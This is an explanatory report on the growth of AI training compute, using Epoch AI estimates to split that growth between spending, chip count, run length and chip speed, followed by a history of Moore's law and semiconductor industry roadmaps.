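# What drives the growth of AI training compute, and how to forecast it after a funding or export shock

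## Training compute, chips and what it means to explain their growth

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. AlexNet, the image classifier that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly a billion times as many. Both figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models and the resources used to train them.

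That increase depended on people paying for it and on engineers being able to build it. Some vocabulary and one equation make it easier to ask clearly how much of the increase each factor caused.

### Chips, factories and data centres

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a great many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training a neural network involves. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The American company Nvidia designs the most popular GPUs for AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. A chip with twice the performance of an H100 counts as two.

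Chips are made in factories called fabs. Each fab works at a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as "3 nm". A smaller number generally means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, fit in the same area. The finished product also includes stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A separate step called advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory.

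These inputs can run short independently. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its output of advanced processors, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A designer who wanted more AI chips that year was therefore more likely to run out of memory or packaging than of processors. The input that limits how many AI chips can be made at a given time is called the binding constraint. While it remains the limit, relieving other shortages does not increase chip production.

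Finished chips go into a data centre, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Here too, a shortage of one input can delay the use of the others. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* reports a warning from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the company could be left with chips in storage because it has nowhere to plug them in. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and fabs. As of October 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, were on course to spend about $700 billion on capex that year, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them, The Business Times reported.

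Statistics on this hardware measure either the stock, which is all the computing capacity already installed, or the flow, which is what buyers add in a given period. The two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in the flow, measured as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, at 2.5x a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at this pace and no chip ever wore out, the latest year's chips would make up 60% of the stock. If sales then held at their current level, the stock would still grow by about 90% over the following year, so a forecaster who took flat orders to mean flat computing power would be badly wrong, at least at first.

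### The compute identity

Four quantities fix the training compute of any model:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

This is an identity, true by definition in the way that distance equals speed times time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses almost the same formula to estimate the compute of models whose developers disclose only their hardware and training time. The formula includes utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips achieve, because they do not sustain the speed manufacturers advertise. Processors wait for data from memory or from other chips, and engineers cannot always divide the work evenly. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its database, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs.

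A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about that of an H100), could reach 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. This size is realistic, because *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports that the largest clusters held tens of thousands of GPUs by late 2024. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's largest model of December 2023.

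Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and doubling two quadruples it. Money and physical constraints are not terms in the identity, but they affect the total through its terms. A bigger budget buys more chips, better chips or a longer run, and a physical obstacle limits one of the same terms. The identity can therefore show which terms grew, but not why.

Estimating training compute requires information that companies increasingly keep private. When a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly. For most language models, the count is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), multiplied by the number of training examples and the number of passes over the data. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the estimate relies on secondhand reports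 of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI classes such estimates as speculative, meaning the true figure could be about 31 times higher or lower. Errors of that size matter little to a trend that spans a factor of a billion, but they matter a great deal to claims that growth sped up or slowed down last year.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's commonly quoted estimate is that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4x a year since 2010. Notable models are those that are highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best of their time at some task. The regression table on the same Epoch AI page gives 4.7x, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of about 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x. At 5x, compute doubles roughly every five months.

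The estimated growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. In an analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. Their training compute grew 5.3x a year from 2010 but 4.2x a year after 2018. Adding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems with unusually large training runs, lowers the 4.2x figure to 3.3x. Over three years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies compute by 36, while 5x a year multiplies it by 125, so the choice of sample can change a forecast as much as a fair-sized shock would.

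In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The gap probably has more to do with what companies disclose than with a halt in growth, but outsiders cannot confirm this from published estimates alone.

Training compute has grown far faster than Moore's law, the standard measure of progress in computing. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4x a year. Over the nearly thirteen years between AlexNet and Grok 4, that pace would have multiplied compute by a little over 80. The actual increase was more than ten million times larger. The comparison is rough, since a chip's speed also depends on how designers arrange its transistors and how precisely it stores numbers. But no plausible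 correction would account for a factor of ten million, so most of the growth in training compute came from something other than denser chips.

### Share, cause and limit

Epoch AI writes that most of the growth in compute "comes from increased spending." A reader could interpret "comes from" in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement about compute growth is between people who interpret it differently.

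Explaining compute growth can mean calculating how much of it each factor accounts for. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on how long big developers can keep their lead, assumes that compute grows 5x a year and hardware improves 1.4x a year. It divides the first rate by the second to get investment growth of about 3.57x a year. Analysts convert such rates into percentage shares by taking logarithms, because the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. On these numbers, investment accounts for about 79% of growth and hardware for 21%. Epoch AI applies the same method to the number of chips, chip speed and training time, which are the physical terms of the identity.

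A driver is a cause of the growth in compute, meaning a factor that would have changed that growth if it had been different. Calling investment a driver therefore means that compute would have grown less without it, which is a judgement about a world that nobody observed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of judgement when it argues that companies may cut their investment sharply if AI fails to earn enough revenue, and that the 5x annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially.

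Other factors are limits, which slow or stop growth only once growth reaches them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that chip production is unlikely to prevent the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". They estimate how far growth could go without predicting whether anyone will pay for it. Some limits are economic rather than physical. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4x per year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense. Longer training has contributed to compute growth for years, but this limit may end its contribution around 2027.

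Suppose a laboratory trained a model last year on 1,000 chips. This year it trains another on 2,000 chips, each four times as fast, for the same number of days and at the same utilisation. Its training compute has grown eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for two thirds of that growth (log 4 divided by log 8) and additional chips for one third.

If the laboratory's board had refused to approve the purchase, the laboratory would have used its 1,000 old chips again and compute would not have grown. By that test, the board's decision caused the entire increase. The building's electricity supply could have run at most 2,500 of the new chips, enough for tenfold growth. This limit explains why compute could not have grown twentyfold, but not why it grew eightfold, because doubling the supply would not have changed the result.

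Causes can also overlap, so their effects need not sum to 100% as shares do. If the chip designer had failed to produce the faster model, the board could have bought another 1,000 old chips, and compute would have doubled instead of growing eightfold. The new design was therefore a cause as well. Without it, this year's compute would be three quarters lower, and without the board's approval it would be seven eighths lower. Those two effects add up to more than the whole, so splitting the credit into percentages that sum to 100 is arithmetic rather than causal explanation.

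### The claim under test

This report tests the claim that decisions about capital and coordination explain the past growth of training compute better than physical limits do. Capital here means the willingness to invest, and coordination means planning across companies, mainly through roadmaps. A roadmap is a shared plan that sets dates for technical targets. Such plans helped the chip industry keep pace with Moore's law.

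Stated this simply, the claim risks being trivially true, because growth that happened cannot have broken a physical law, and a limit that nobody reached explains none of that growth. The claim is worth testing only in a stronger form, which is that physical limits seldom set the pace. For most of the period, more money or better planning would have produced more compute, and less money or worse planning would have produced less. Long stretches in which funding was plentiful but compute stalled would cast serious doubt on this stronger claim.

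A growth curve alone doesn't show what caused the growth. When Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, its researchers wrote that they could not tell why. One plausible explanation they offered is that early experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. The researchers said they were not confident in this explanation, which involves both money and engineering.

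Shortages make it harder to separate decisions from limits. A designer who cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory this quarter faces a hard limit that money cannot remove within the month. But the shortage exists partly because memory makers did not build more plants several years earlier. Bengio and colleagues put the time to build a fab at three to five years. The shortage behaves like a limit within that lead time, the delay between a decision to invest and usable compute. Over a decade, it looks much more like the result of a decision. The distance between atoms in a silicon crystal, by contrast, is a limit that no investment could ever have changed.

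If decisions rather than physical laws set the pace of growth in training compute, that pace can change quickly. A company can reverse a decision to invest within a quarter, and a government can withdraw permission to export chips overnight. A forecaster then can't extend the curve as confidently, and has to follow the financial news. In late 2026, some of the people funding the growth were losing confidence. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, published on 25 November, put the yield on CoreWeave's bonds at almost 18%. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a young company that borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them out, and a yield that high makes new borrowing close to unaffordable.

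However, a company can cancel a data centre order much faster than it can reverse the cancellation. Cancelling can take an afternoon, but if the company changes its mind a year later, it still has to build the data centre, and Epoch AI puts the construction time of the largest sites at about two years.

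## How past growth divides into more chips, longer runs and faster chips

Forecasting how a funding cut or an export ban would affect training compute is easier if we know how fast each term of the compute identity has grown. Epoch AI has estimated these growth rates for frontier models since 2018. The same growth can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar, using estimates of training cost. The percentages from the two methods measure different things.

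### Chips, speed and time

Epoch AI took three terms of the identity (number of chips, speed per chip and training time) and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each over time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth by a constant factor each year, and its slope gives the factor. Epoch used bootstrapping to check how much the result depended on which models were in the data. It drew models at random from the original set, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, then fitted the lines again, and repeated this 500 times.

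| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | |

Each factor's share of the growth is the natural logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The logarithms are 0.525 for the number of chips (1.69), 0.425 for the length of runs (1.53) and 0.344 for chip speed (1.41), which add up to 1.294. The shares are therefore 41%, 33% and 27%, which sum to 101% because of rounding. More chips and longer runs together account for nearly three quarters of the growth.

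However, the three growth rates multiply to only about 3.65x a year, while measured compute grew 4.17x, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than two over six years. The rates fall short because data is missing. A developer may name its chips without saying how many it used or for how long, so each trend line is fitted to a different set of models. If all three lines covered the same models, their growth rates would multiply to that of the product. When Epoch AI multiplied the terms only for models where it knew all three, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

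That test supports the total more than the shares. Epoch AI divides each logarithm by the sum of the three, which spreads the missing growth across the three factors in proportion, but most of it could belong to one factor. If it all came from longer runs, training time would account for 40% of growth, more than the number of chips. If it all came from faster chips, their share would rise to 35%.

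Epoch AI left out utilisation, the remaining term of the identity, because it had estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation grew about 1.1x a year, which would account for roughly 7% of compute growth.

The shares also depend on which models and dates are included. The number of chips accounts for 40% of growth among the ten largest models at any time, and 48% among the five largest. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. If the other rates stayed the same, faster chips would then account for a third of total growth.

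Training time's share of growth is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI attributes about a third of scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, but the share is about a fifth based on the rates for frontier language models since 2020 (1.4x for training time, 5x for compute). If runs soon stop getting longer, the growth rate would therefore fall by between a fifth and a third on a logarithmic scale. Faster chips account for little more than a third of growth whichever of these estimates is used.

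### Dividing the same growth by money

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 frontier models, using data from late 2015 to the end of 2023. They found that the cost had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

This cost is much smaller than the price of the hardware, because chips remain useful after a training run ends. Cottier and colleagues charge each run only for the value that its chips lose during the run, a method called amortisation:

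training cost ≈ value per chip at the start × number of chips × years of training × 0.32 + cost of electricity

The value per chip includes a share of the server and the network. It falls as chips age, to about 72% of the purchase price after one year, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. The factor of 0.32 is the rate at which chips lose value during the run. By this formula, a 90-day run on new chips costs about 8% of their purchase price, plus electricity. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, while the amortised cost of the training run was about $40 million.

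On average, the chips make up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%. The estimate leaves out the data centre building, interest on loans, the purchase of training data, experiments before the final run, and staff. In a separate analysis of four models, Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 29–49% of the full cost of development.

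If spending grew 2.4x a year and compute grew 4.17x, spending accounts for 61% of the growth (log 2.4 divided by log 4.17). The other 39% is growth in compute per dollar, at about 1.74x a year. The confidence interval for spending growth alone gives a spending share of 49% to 75%, and the two growth rates cover slightly different years.

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another source of doubt. Google designs these AI chips itself and doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. The estimates are low. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, trained on TPUs, used more than twice the compute of GPT-4 but cost only $30 million by this method. Without the models trained on TPUs, cost grew about 3.0x a year, and spending accounts for 77% of compute growth.

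More recent figures also suggest that spending accounts for well over 60% of compute growth. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year and the compute of frontier language models grows 5x, so spending accounts for 78% of the growth on a log scale. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 cost $500 million to train, 12.5 times as much as GPT-4, and used about 24 times the compute. By the same measure, spending accounts for 80% of that increase. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but 60% looks like a cautious estimate for the years since 2020.

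Compute per dollar rose only partly because chips got cheaper for the same work. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU performance per dollar improves by about 1.38x a year for 32-bit calculations, which leaves about 1.26x a year to explain. Much of that probably comes from lower-precision numbers. Chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits, and developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, states that the compute figures are not adjusted for precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, so some of the recorded growth consists of smaller operations.

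### Why the two splits do not add up

Adding the 61% for spending to the 41% for the number of chips would count the same chips twice, because developers spend the money on chips and on running them.

If the number of chips grew 1.69x a year and training time grew 1.53x, chip-hours grew about 2.6x a year. Spending grew 2.4x, so the cost of running one chip for one hour hardly changed, given the uncertainty in both figures, and nearly all the extra money paid for more chip-hours. Compute grew faster than spending mainly because each chip performed more operations per hour.

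A forecaster needs the physical split to estimate the effect of a limit on a single term, such as a maximum length for training runs, and the split by money to estimate the effect of a smaller budget.

### Evidence from AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 AI supercomputers (large clusters of AI chips on a single campus) that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

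The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year, so each accounts for about half of the growth. In January 2019, the leading system with the most chips was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, with 27,648. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, all several generations newer than Summit's.

The 1.6x growth in speed per chip is higher than both the 1.41x in Epoch AI's split and the general trend for AI chips, which is 1.38x a year at 16-bit precision. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading supercomputers mostly used the best chips on the market instead of average ones. If so, part of the gain came from which chips the owners chose to buy.

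These figures describe peak speed and leave out training time. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year, counting each chip at its fastest number format. Multiplying that by the 1.4x annual growth in training time gives 4.2x, which matches the growth of the largest training runs. The match is reassuring, but the check isn't fully independent, because the team included Epoch AI researchers and drew partly on Epoch AI's database. The data also cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

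The largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed, so the size of the biggest existing machine probably did not limit those runs. However, a laboratory can only use machines it owns or rents, and it needs much of that capacity for experiments and serving customers.

The hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9x a year, and their power demand grew 2.0x. Measured by cost, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in performance. Measured by electricity, higher power demand also accounts for about 70%, and more efficient hardware accounts for the other 30%. Measured by chip count, using more chips accounts for only half. All three calculations divide the same growth, so a percentage attributed to scale means little unless the measure of scale is also given.

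Pilz and colleagues also give two reasons why their estimate of cost growth, 1.9x a year, is lower than the 2.4x that Cottier and colleagues found. One reason, that runs are getting longer, is sound. A longer run occupies a cluster for more of its life, so the cost charged to each run rises faster than the cost of the cluster. If run length grows 1.4x a year, this would raise 1.9x to about 2.7x, which is more than enough to explain the difference. The other reason, rising staff costs, can't be right, because the 2.4x figure includes only hardware and electricity.

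### From shares to causes

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls the number of chips the most significant "driver" of scaling since 2018, but its only evidence is the share of growth attributed to chip count.

Buyers got faster chips partly by paying more for each one, although the physical split counts chip speed separately from the terms that money buys directly. The cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9x a year while their chip count grew 1.6x, so the cost per chip, including its server and network, rose by about 19% a year. On a log scale, that increase is equivalent to a little over a third of the gain in speed per chip. Chip companies had also invested in designing and manufacturing the faster chips, and neither split includes that spending.

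Higher spending contributed more to compute growth than gains in compute per dollar, but most of the growth needed both, so either factor's share can be misleading. By a rough calculation, compute growing at 4.17x a year increases about 5,300-fold in six years. If developers had kept their training budgets flat while compute per dollar rose by 1.74x a year, compute would have grown only 28-fold. That is about half a percent of the actual increase, even though compute per dollar has a 39% share. If budgets had risen by 2.4x a year while compute per dollar stayed flat, compute would have grown about 190-fold, or less than 4% of the actual increase.

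Even this calculation assumes that spending and chip progress were independent, which they probably were not. With frozen budgets, chip designers would have had less revenue and less reason to build faster AI chips, so the 28-fold estimate is probably too high. Without better chips, investors might have lost interest, so the 190-fold estimate may be too high as well. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment pays for better infrastructure, the infrastructure produces more capable AI systems, and those systems attract users and further investment.

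In the same data, the performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, while that of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9x. Both groups had access to improving chips, so better chips alone can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that company budgets grew more. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, however, since public laboratories bought machines for many kinds of scientific work and had less need to train ever larger AI models.

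### The missing models of 2026

All of these splits depend on what developers disclose, and the data are weakest for the newest models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on how much developers reveal about pretraining (the main phase of training), treats compute, duration and hardware as separate disclosures. A developer that names the type of chip it used but not the number gets no credit for hardware. A physical split requires the number of chips, their type and the duration of the run. The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published the training compute needed to check the result.

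When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for the others. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which include many current frontier models. Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, so their scores may relate to training compute differently.

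Published estimates of a model's training compute can differ by more than a factor of three. One Epoch AI table lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another lists it at 2.1 × 10²⁶.

The only published estimate clearly above Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP appears to be a guess in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*. The post assumes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a current model, "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". Neither Anthropic, which developed Mythos 5, nor OpenAI, which developed GPT-5.5, has confirmed the figure.

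A run of that size was possible. About 420,000 H100-equivalents could complete it in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. But having enough chips is poor evidence that the run took place.

Estimates of a developer's total compute are the best available substitute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 4x a year, close to the long-run growth of training compute. But total capacity and training compute can grow at different rates, because a company decides how much of its capacity to use for any single run. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments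 instead of final training runs.

Growth in the largest runs could slow while total compute keeps rising. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to long runs. It adds that Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which would have given other developers less reason to copy its scale.

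The uncertainty about 2026 affects both a forecast's starting point and its growth rate. At 5x a year, starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶ makes every later milestone arrive about seven months earlier.

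## The case that investment and shared planning drove the growth

Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute, but this does not show what would have happened if people had decided differently. Chips offer the best evidence on that question, because their makers have left sixty years of forecasts, plans and accounts. The case that decisions drove progress in chips has three premises. First, each generation of chips required many firms to make expensive choices at about the same time. Second, the firms made those choices because each expected the others to keep pace. Third, chips would have improved more slowly without that expectation and the money behind it.

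### A forecast about costs

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a company should put on one chip. A wafer, the silicon disc that chips are cut from, costs about the same to process no matter how many components it holds, so fitting more on it makes each one cheaper. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a flaw, and one flaw can ruin it.

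Suppose a chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components and 90% of the chips working, each usable component costs $1.11. With 50 components and 60% working, it costs 33 cents. With 200 components and 5% working, it costs $1. The cheapest design has an intermediate number of components, and that number rises as factories learn to avoid flaws.

Moore plotted the number of components in the cheapest design over time. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, which showed the number doubling every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line to predict 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. Moore was forecasting what would be worth making, and he thought that factories could already work finely enough to build such a chip.

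Moore's forecast held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the next ten years instead of the ten he predicted, so he was off by a factor of two after a roughly five-hundredfold increase. But the trend was less regular than it later looked. When Moore redrew his graph in 1975, he plotted nothing for 1965 to 1968 because no product from those years came close to the complexity that factories could have delivered. Robert Noyce, Moore's Intel co-founder, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, and readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth.

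Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, also looked at where the growth had come from. According to Kyu, in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, larger chips and finer lines had together multiplied the number of components by 640, and cleverer design had multiplied it by another 100, which is about 42% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Moore believed that design could add only another factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. It slowed almost at once, because a new type of memory chip on which he had based his timing proved too sensitive to natural radiation and failed in the market.

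*The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) gives the revised rate as a doubling every 18 months. Many journalists have used the same figure, but Moore's own figure was two years.

### Why each generation needed many firms

Chipmaking is a long series of steps, and changing one usually requires changing the steps before and after it. Printing finer lines requires a new machine to project the pattern, a new light-sensitive coating to record it, new masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and new instruments to find smaller flaws. Different companies make these products, and each product is of little use without the others.

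Moore's own companies deepened this dependence. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, describes how Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and left long-range research to larger companies such as IBM. Other chipmakers copied them. Long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities and consortia, which had to finish compatible work at the same time without fully knowing one another's plans.

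The cost of taking part also kept rising. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Schaller puts the cost of a new fab at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, both in mid-1990s dollars, so it doubled every 4.3 years. Kyu gives $14 billion for 2015. In 2024 TSMC announced that its first three fabs in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, or about $22 billion each.

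Kyu thinks the law still roughly holds, but these figures suggest it has weakened. If the cost of a fab had doubled every four years from 1995, it would have reached $48 billion by 2015. Fabs differ in size, so the comparison is inexact. The later figures also include inflation, so the real slowdown is larger.

Even so, few companies could afford such bills alone. By the mid-1990s IBM was building a fab with Toshiba, and Motorola was building one with Siemens. Dan Hutcheson, an industry analyst whom Schaller quotes, predicted that expense would end Moore's law before physical limits did because transistors would stop getting cheaper between 2003 and 2005, but his date was off by years.

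The most expensive shared project was extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit's pattern onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. The best machines of the 2000s used a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so engineers had to guide it through a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers set up a company that paid US national laboratories to develop the technology, at a cost of about $250 million. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, joined later and took on the work of turning the research into a product.

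In 2012 ASML still had no EUV machine fit for mass production, so it asked its customers to help fund development. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of its shares for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research over five years. Only the €1.4 billion paid for development, because ASML passed the proceeds of the share sale on to its other shareholders. The three customers competed with one another, and ASML remained free to sell the results to any chipmaker. Each expected to need an EUV machine, but none had good reason to pay the whole cost of developing one that its rivals could also buy.

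EUV was late despite the investment. Engineers struggled for years to make the light source bright enough, and chipmakers began mass production with EUV only around 2019.

The 2012 programme also aimed to build machines for wafers 450 millimetres across, 50% wider than the standard size. ASML paused that work in 2013, and the industry never switched. Larger wafers raised engineering problems, but the main obstacle seems to have been that too few chipmakers and suppliers believed the others would pay for the change. Both projects had the same backers, but the one that ended was the one that companies no longer expected each other to support.

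### How the forecast became a schedule

Almost nobody acted on Moore's forecast in 1975. In an interview thirty years later, he said he did not think anyone had been planning a business around it. Competition from Japan in DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers, first made the pace hard to ignore.

From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government brought the country's five main electronics companies together to improve their production methods, and paid 40% of the cost, about $250 million. For the next DRAM generation, the 64-kilobit chip, American firms tried to introduce techniques they would need for the generation after it, and ran late. Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Memory chips get cheaper to make as volume rises, so the Japanese firms could undercut their American competitors, and by 1983 they held three quarters of the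 world DRAM market.

After that, every memory maker knew the consequences of missing a generation. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, DRAM density doubled about every 26 months, much more regularly than chip complexity had grown in the 1960s. In a 1996 interview that Schaller quotes, Moore said everyone in the industry recognised that a company that did not stay on this curve would fall behind.

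American chipmakers responded to Japan by planning together. In 1987 they founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that the US government helped to fund. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe the planning workshops of 1987 and 1988, which covered about 30 topics, from lithography to packaging. The lithography group saw that new machines took a long time to develop, so the industry had to choose quickly to produce 0.35-micrometre lines by 1993. SEMATECH met that goal, although the planners had set the date long before they knew which machine would make it possible. The group's options included X-ray lithography, but the industry eventually used an improved version of its existing optical method.

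In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas to write a roadmap for the next 15 years. Moore chaired the meeting. The document gave target values for every third year:

| Target in the 1992 roadmap | 1992 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 0.5 micrometres | 0.10 micrometres |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 16 megabits | 16 gigabits |
| Logic gates on a chip | 300,000 | 20 million |
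| Cost of processing a wafer, per square centimetre | $4.00 | $3.50 |

Eleven working groups then set out what these targets required of each technology. They also divided the cost, with 35% for lithography and 25% for wiring and etching. A company that made coatings or etching machines could therefore see what its product had to do, by which year and at roughly what price. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Raj Gupta, the head of the chemical company Rohm and Haas, describing the roadmap in almost those terms.

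The 1994 edition assumed that chips would become four times as complex every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but Spencer and Seidel report that the participants planned for no slowdown because they could not agree on when or how one would happen. This is good evidence for the premise about expectations. Hundreds of engineers committed themselves to a rate that many of their colleagues doubted, because a common target was more useful to them than a disputed forecast.

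The roadmaps also suggested who should pay. According to Kyu, companies were to develop the next two generations with their own money. The whole research community would share the cost of the following two, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead the search for ideas for later generations. In 1998 the American industry invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to take part, and the international roadmap continued until 2015.

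It is less clear how much the roadmaps achieved. Spencer and Seidel credit them with a profound effect on American research, but both men worked for SEMATECH and helped produce the roadmaps. Kyu started from the hypothesis that the roadmaps mattered, but found that they didn't account for the market or explain how to carry out the research. In Kyu's view, they worked only as guides, like advice from expert consultants.

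The roadmaps served some companies better than others. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law because Intel could keep to it only if other firms developed the necessary materials and machines. Establishing and managing the roadmaps let them steer when those firms did this work, which helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. On this account, Intel did much of the coordinating and had a strong interest in the result.

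### Whether chips would have improved more slowly

The 64-kilobit DRAM is the clearest case of investment preventing a slowdown. Before Japanese firms entered the market, so few companies could make advanced memory chips that delays at several of them would have postponed a whole generation. American firms fell behind schedule on the 64-kilobit chip, but it came out on time because Japanese firms had invested in making it. Without them, it might have arrived up to two years later.

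Comparing the 1994 roadmap with Kyu's dates for high-performance processors shows that the industry repeatedly beat a schedule many experts already thought too ambitious. It could not have done so if physics had fixed the fastest possible pace.

| Smallest feature | Date in the 1994 roadmap | First processors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 micrometres | 1995 | March 1995 |
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | January 1998 |
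| 0.18 micrometres | 2001 | October 1999 |
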